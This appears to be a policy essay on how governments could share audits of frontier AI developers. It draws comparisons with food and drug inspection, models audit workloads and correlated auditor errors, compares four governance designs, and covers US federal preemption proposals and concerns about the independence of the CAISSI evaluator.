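Selective reliance on audit reports is also a bigger risk with AI than with food. A cannery usually has only one or two recent reports to choose from, but an AI developer with twelve can quote the most favorable one, and a state that wants the company's next data center can accept that report and ignore the rest.

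Many of the lessons from food inspection apply even when there are few firms. Someone still has to watch auditors at work, and an authority that asks another to act still has to hand over the evidence. Lessons that rely on a large number of firms apply less well to AI. A food agency can compare an inspector's findings across dozens of plants, but an AI auditor may see only one or two developers a year. If all its reports are clean, nobody can tell from the results alone whether the auditor was lenient or the companies were careful. State food inspectors also save money by living near the plants, an advantage an Illinois official wouldn't have when examining a company in San Francisco.

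Drug plants are a closer match. A factory in Ireland may make the same tablets for the United States, Europe and Japan, and all three regulators want to know about the same building, records and staff. One good inspection can answer most of their questions. But a fault the inspector misses can reach patients in every market at once, just as a fault in an AI model can reach users everywhere.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because the United States and the European Union both have many drug plants and can trade inspections. Most American frontier developers are in California, so Illinois has little to offer California in exchange. Under an AI agreement, many members would therefore rely on a few. This is more like the medical device program, in which five regulators share a set of auditors, than like a swap of inspections between equals.

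### Sixty audits or five

Suppose 12 jurisdictions each want an annual audit of five developers. If each jurisdiction arranges its own audits, the developers face a total of 60 a year. If all 12 accept the same audit of each developer, the total falls to five.

The difference matters because qualified people are scarce. If one audit takes 20 person-months, 60 audits need 100 people working full time for a year, while five audits need about eight. The 20 person-months is a guess, but 60 audits would need 12 times as many people as five whatever the true figure is.

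The real saving would be smaller, because the jurisdictions don't all ask the same questions. The EU, for example, asks about harmful manipulation, and the invented state of Franklin asks about smaller disasters. If every jurisdiction added its own supplement to each audit, and each supplement took a tenth of the work of a full audit, the total would be 5 + (60 × 0.1) = 11 full audits' worth of work, which is still less than a fifth of 60.

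Before accepting one another's audits, the jurisdictions also have to check that the auditors are competent. If each of the 12 has its own auditing program and they make separate agreements in pairs, the number of pairs is

12 × 11 / 2 = 66

and each pair really needs two assessments, one in each direction, unless the two sides do them jointly. If the group assesses every program once against a common standard, it needs only 12. A thirteenth member would add 12 more pairs under the first method and one more assessment under the second.

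The common standard saves work only if members trust whoever carries out the assessments. If all 12 insist on checking the results themselves, they are back to the pairwise method. Most would probably trust a team drawn from several members, like the teams that visit applicants to the drug inspectors' scheme PIC/S.

### When the shared auditor is wrong

If 12 jurisdictions share one audit, a mistake in it affects all of them. For example, if the auditor has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous gap in a developer's safeguards, there is a 20 percent chance that all 12 jurisdictions miss it.

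Twelve auditors would almost never all miss the same gap if their mistakes were independent. But they would use similar methods, so some of their mistakes would be the same. Suppose that half of the 20 percent consists of gaps that no current method can find. For the other gaps, each auditor then has a one in nine chance of a miss, independently of the others. The chance that everyone misses the gap would be:

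| Auditors per developer | Audits a year | Chance that all miss the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 10 | 11.1% |
| 12 | 60 | 10.0% |

On these assumptions, the second auditor provides nearly all the protection, and the next ten together add about one percentage point. The percentages are invented, but the result should roughly hold whenever auditors share many of the same blind spots. It supports having two teams audit each developer separately, rather than 12.

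A shared auditor can also raise a false alarm, which could delay a safe model in 12 jurisdictions at once. For this reason, developers who want a single audit to save money should also want a second opinion.

### Four designs

Governments could organize AI audits in at least four ways. The entries below describe the most likely version of each, and the entry on a single federal regime follows the leading proposal in Congress.

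| | Single federal regime | Federal standards, state programs | Agreement among states | One audit, many authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the standard** | Congress and a federal agency | Federal agency; states may add to it | Member states together | Members together, with national or state supplements |
| **Who audits** | Private auditors with federal licenses | State staff or state-approved auditors | Auditors approved by any member | Auditors recognized by the whole group |
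| **Who pays** | Developer | State and federal governments, or developer fees | Developer fees, ideally through a common fund | Developer, directly or through a common fund |
| **Who can refuse a result** | Federal agency | Federal agency, by rejecting a state's program | Any member, with reasons | Each authority, for its own legal decisions |
| **If one party fails** | States can't step in while the ban on their laws lasts | Federal agency takes over, if it has the staff | Others stop accepting that member's audits | Everyone gets the same bad audit, but any member can order another |

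### A single federal regime

The leading proposal of this kind is the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how its audits would work. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, each large developer would have to hire a federally licensed auditor. The auditor would check whether the developer had complied with the law and whether its safeguards against catastrophic risk were adequate. This goes further than Illinois, where a company can pass by following its own framework, even if that framework is weak.

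CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, could order more audits, for instance after a serious incident. Auditors might have to issue a supplement if a model turned out to have abilities that undermined their earlier conclusion. Fines for violations could reach $1 million a day.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far. One of his main reasons is that CAISSI could write detailed rules on auditors' licenses, conflicts of interest and minimum standards for audits. The Illinois act gives the state no explicit power to make such rules. Bullock expects auditors in Illinois to compete to be the least trouble to the companies that pay them, a worry that the pollution audits in Gujarat support. He also doubts that Illinois has the capacity to run a complex program for out-of-state technology companies.

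Bullock also notes that the federal draft would let CAISSI punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but leaves unclear what happens if the auditor finds the safeguards inadequate. Better audits would be much less useful if developers could ignore the findings.

In exchange for the federal rules, states would lose for three years the power to enforce laws "specifically" regulating the development of AI models. They could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, and laws about how companies offer or use AI after its release. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the ban to affect the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws most. Bullock thinks courts would probably apply it more widely. He says nobody can be sure how widely, because no existing federal law uses the same phrase. He would consider the ban a very reasonable compromise if it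 replaced only the state frontier laws with similar federal ones, but he thinks the draft as written would do more harm than good.

The draft defines development to include a company's pre-release decision about whether a model meets its safety thresholds. Much of the Illinois audit concerns such decisions, so the audit would probably not survive, though some of the state's rules on incidents after release might. Illinois could then receive reports of accidents but have no power to order an audit of the company responsible.

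Federal preemption would also leave foreign audits in place. If nine of the 12 jurisdictions in the example were American states and three were foreign governments, preemption would remove 45 of the 60 audits. The three foreign governments would still order 15, and the federal government would add ten by auditing twice a year. The total of 25 would be a large improvement on 60, but still more than shared auditing would require.

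### What the companies want

Software companies' main complaint about state AI laws is that they differ from state to state. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for large software companies, has long raised this objection. A company that has to prove the same thing in 12 formats spends money and expert time that could go into safety. The objection would be strong if a developer faced 60 audits, but it is weaker against today's laws, because only Illinois requires an audit and a developer can write much the same report for all three states.

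OpenAI published a blueprint for national rules on June 2, 2026. According to Khan's critique, the blueprint would have Congress adopt the main features of the three state laws and preempt state laws on the same risks. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year, and common standards would let one audit count in several jurisdictions. CAISSI would also test the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and the developer could release the model if CAISSI missed its deadline.

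This would give developers predictable dates and prevent a slow agency from holding up a harmless product indefinitely. But the test would protect the public least when CAISSI had too few people to finish it, and the FDA's record of missed food inspections suggests that such shortages would happen. Khan proposes a limited extension when the agency runs late, which seems a better compromise.

Khan's strongest criticism is that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISSI would need years to develop test methods and certify auditors. If the cancellation came first, there would be no working audits in the meantime. Suppose the Great American AI Act became law on July 1, 2027, and the ban on state laws began that day. Illinois's audit requirement, due to start on January 1, 2028, would never take effect. Developers would have until July 1, 2028, to hire a federal auditor, and CAISSI would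 have to write the rules and license the auditors before then. If CAISSI ran late, as new agencies often do, the states would have no power to fill the gap.

Because of the three-year limit, the state laws could take effect again in July 2030. A developer might then need two federal audits and an Illinois audit every year, unless Illinois accepted the federal ones through its interoperability clause.

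Khan also questions the need for private auditors. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many firms to examine, as with the hundreds of cloud services that federal agencies use. With about five developers, government staff could do the audits themselves, and no developer would be paying its own examiner. At the earlier guess of 20 person-months an audit, ten audits a year would take about 17 people. At $500,000 per person, they would cost $8.5 million a year, a small part of the $100 million a year that the draft would authorize for CAISSI. The harder part would be hiring them, because they could earn far more at the companies they would audit.

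### Where the federal bills stand

None of this is law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and that labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

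On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Its provisions for audits and transparency reports come from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In their summary, the sponsors promise uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

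Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19 and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. There is very little time to pass the bill, which will die if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this change could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Developers should therefore plan for the state laws to take effect as written.

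### The case for keeping state powers

According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argues that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. This is a reasonable argument for testing the most dangerous abilities nationally, since no state has the classified information such tests may need. But contaminated food crosses state lines too, and Congress has let states keep their own food laws and inspectors.

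State officials answer that they have acted and Congress hasn't. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to reject a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, partly because it offered nothing in place of the laws it would suspend. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium. The Great American AI Act addresses part of their complaint by offering a federal replacement and letting state attorneys general sue to stop violations. But they would be enforcing a federal law that they couldn't strengthen if it proved too weak.

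States can also try policies that Congress isn't ready to adopt. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes state laws as test beds for a national one. California lawmakers added an outside evaluator requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York dropped a similar requirement. Illinois kept its audit requirement, so it is the only state about to test whether mandatory audits work. A federal ban on such state requirements in 2027 would end that test before the first audit report.

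Having two levels of government also helps when one of them fails. In September 2026, President Trump asked AI companies for voluntary "self-policing", and his administration hasn't said how it will check that they comply. If federal enforcement stays this light, the state laws will be the only binding ones in the United States. The case for leaving power with the states is weakest on capacity, because a state that employs nobody who can judge an audit may give its residents a false sense of safety.

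### Federal standards with state programs

Congress could instead copy meat inspection and let states run their own audit programs if those were "at least equal to" a federal one. States would keep their laws, and the federal government would help fund their programs and take over any that fell short.

Without changes, this design would be wasteful, because nine states with equally good programs would all audit the same five developers. The federal agency could avoid this by choosing one lead state for each developer and requiring the others to accept its audit, though they could still add supplements. California would lead most of the audits because most of the companies are there. It would need far more experts than any other state, and it would have the most to lose in taxes and jobs if a company moved away after a harsh report.

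The federal takeover might not work either. The USDA already has meat inspectors who can replace a state's, but CAISI would have to keep a team ready for takeovers, which it couldn't easily do on its present budget of $10 million a year.

### An agreement among states

States can coordinate AI audits without waiting for Congress. California, New York and Illinois already use similar definitions and thresholds, so they could agree on a common audit standard, a shared list of approved auditors and a rule for accepting one another's results. Taxation offers a precedent. States created the Multistate Tax Commission through an agreement that took effect in 1967, and it audits companies for several member states at once.

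The states would first need to change their laws, because none of the three laws lets a state accept another state's audit. Congress must also consent to some agreements between states, mainly those that increase the states' power and reduce the federal government's. The Multistate Tax Commission operates without that consent, but it is less certain that an AI agreement that included foreign governments could do the same.

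Each member could refuse an audit if it gave reasons, and could suspend a state whose auditors had become careless. None of this would require a vote in Congress. But the design has no backup if a large program such as California's collapses, so members should pay into a reserve for a replacement. Federal preemption could also end the arrangement suddenly, which makes it hard to persuade a state to spend much on it now.

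### One audit that many authorities accept

The fourth design would apply the medical device program's single audit to AI developers. Franklin could restrict a model that Illinois allows, even though both would rely on the same audit report.

This design works best for a small number of developers that operate worldwide. It removes most of the duplication without requiring Illinois and the EU to agree on what counts as a catastrophe, and any member that distrusts a report can still order its own test. It can also exist alongside any of the other three designs. For example, a federal regime or a group of states could join as one member. Bullock notes that Section 411 of the Great American AI Act would have federal agencies work with allied governments on technical standards, which could be a start.

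A single set of audit standards also lets companies focus their lobbying in one place, which Khan warns makes it easier for the industry to shape the rules everywhere at once. Five developers with large policy departments could dominate a standards committee, particularly if few governments sent anyone with technical knowledge. The members should publish drafts and companies' comments on them, and the authorities should have the final vote.

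Governments can also cut off a shared auditor's access. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A similar order could stop a European auditor partway through testing an American model. CSIS says the June order also covered Claude Mythos 5, which the UK AI Security Institute was testing by July, so the restriction evidently didn't keep every foreign evaluator out for long. Still, an agreement should guarantee recognized auditors access during such an order, or at least require the government concerned to tell the other members that the audit is incomplete.

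### An evaluator that reports to the White House

Any of these designs could include a lead evaluator whose test results the other authorities use. CAISSI is the obvious American candidate. The proposals from OpenAI and in the Great American AI Act both give it a central role, but refer to it by its earlier name.

The center's independence is now in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On November 8, the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House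 office. Its account, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former officials who wouldn't be named.

The center was already unstable. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also the center's acting director. The center has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

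Some people see advantages in the new arrangement because officials close to the president may get more money and attention. Political control also doesn't have to disqualify an evaluator. European regulators rely on the FDA's drug inspections even though the FDA belongs to a department run by a political appointee. But they have assessed the FDA and can see its full reports.

No one has shown that the White House changed any of CAISSI's findings, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had. Suppose CAISSI finds that a model from Tamarack, the invented developer, can break into hospital networks, and a White House official who wants to help the company asks for a milder summary. If Illinois and the EU see only the summary, they will both conclude that the model is safer than it is. With 12 jurisdictions relying on the center, one such request could mislead all of them.

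Partners could protect themselves by requiring the center to send its full technical report to them and the White House at the same time. If secrecy prevents that, a cleared expert from another member should compare the testers' own draft with the final version and report any change in the conclusions. A second evaluator outside the US government should repeat some of the tests. An evaluator can lose its independence between reviews, so a change in who its staff report to should trigger a new assessment, as a change in testing methods would.

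The Great American AI Act would solve only part of the problem. It would give the center a permanent legal basis and ten times its present budget, and move it out of its parent institute. But the commerce secretary would appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The center would also license private auditors and could revoke their licenses. An administration that wanted to protect a favored developer could then pressure both the government's testers and the company's auditor through the same office. Congress could make this harder by giving the director a fixed term and letting auditors appeal to a court before losing a license.
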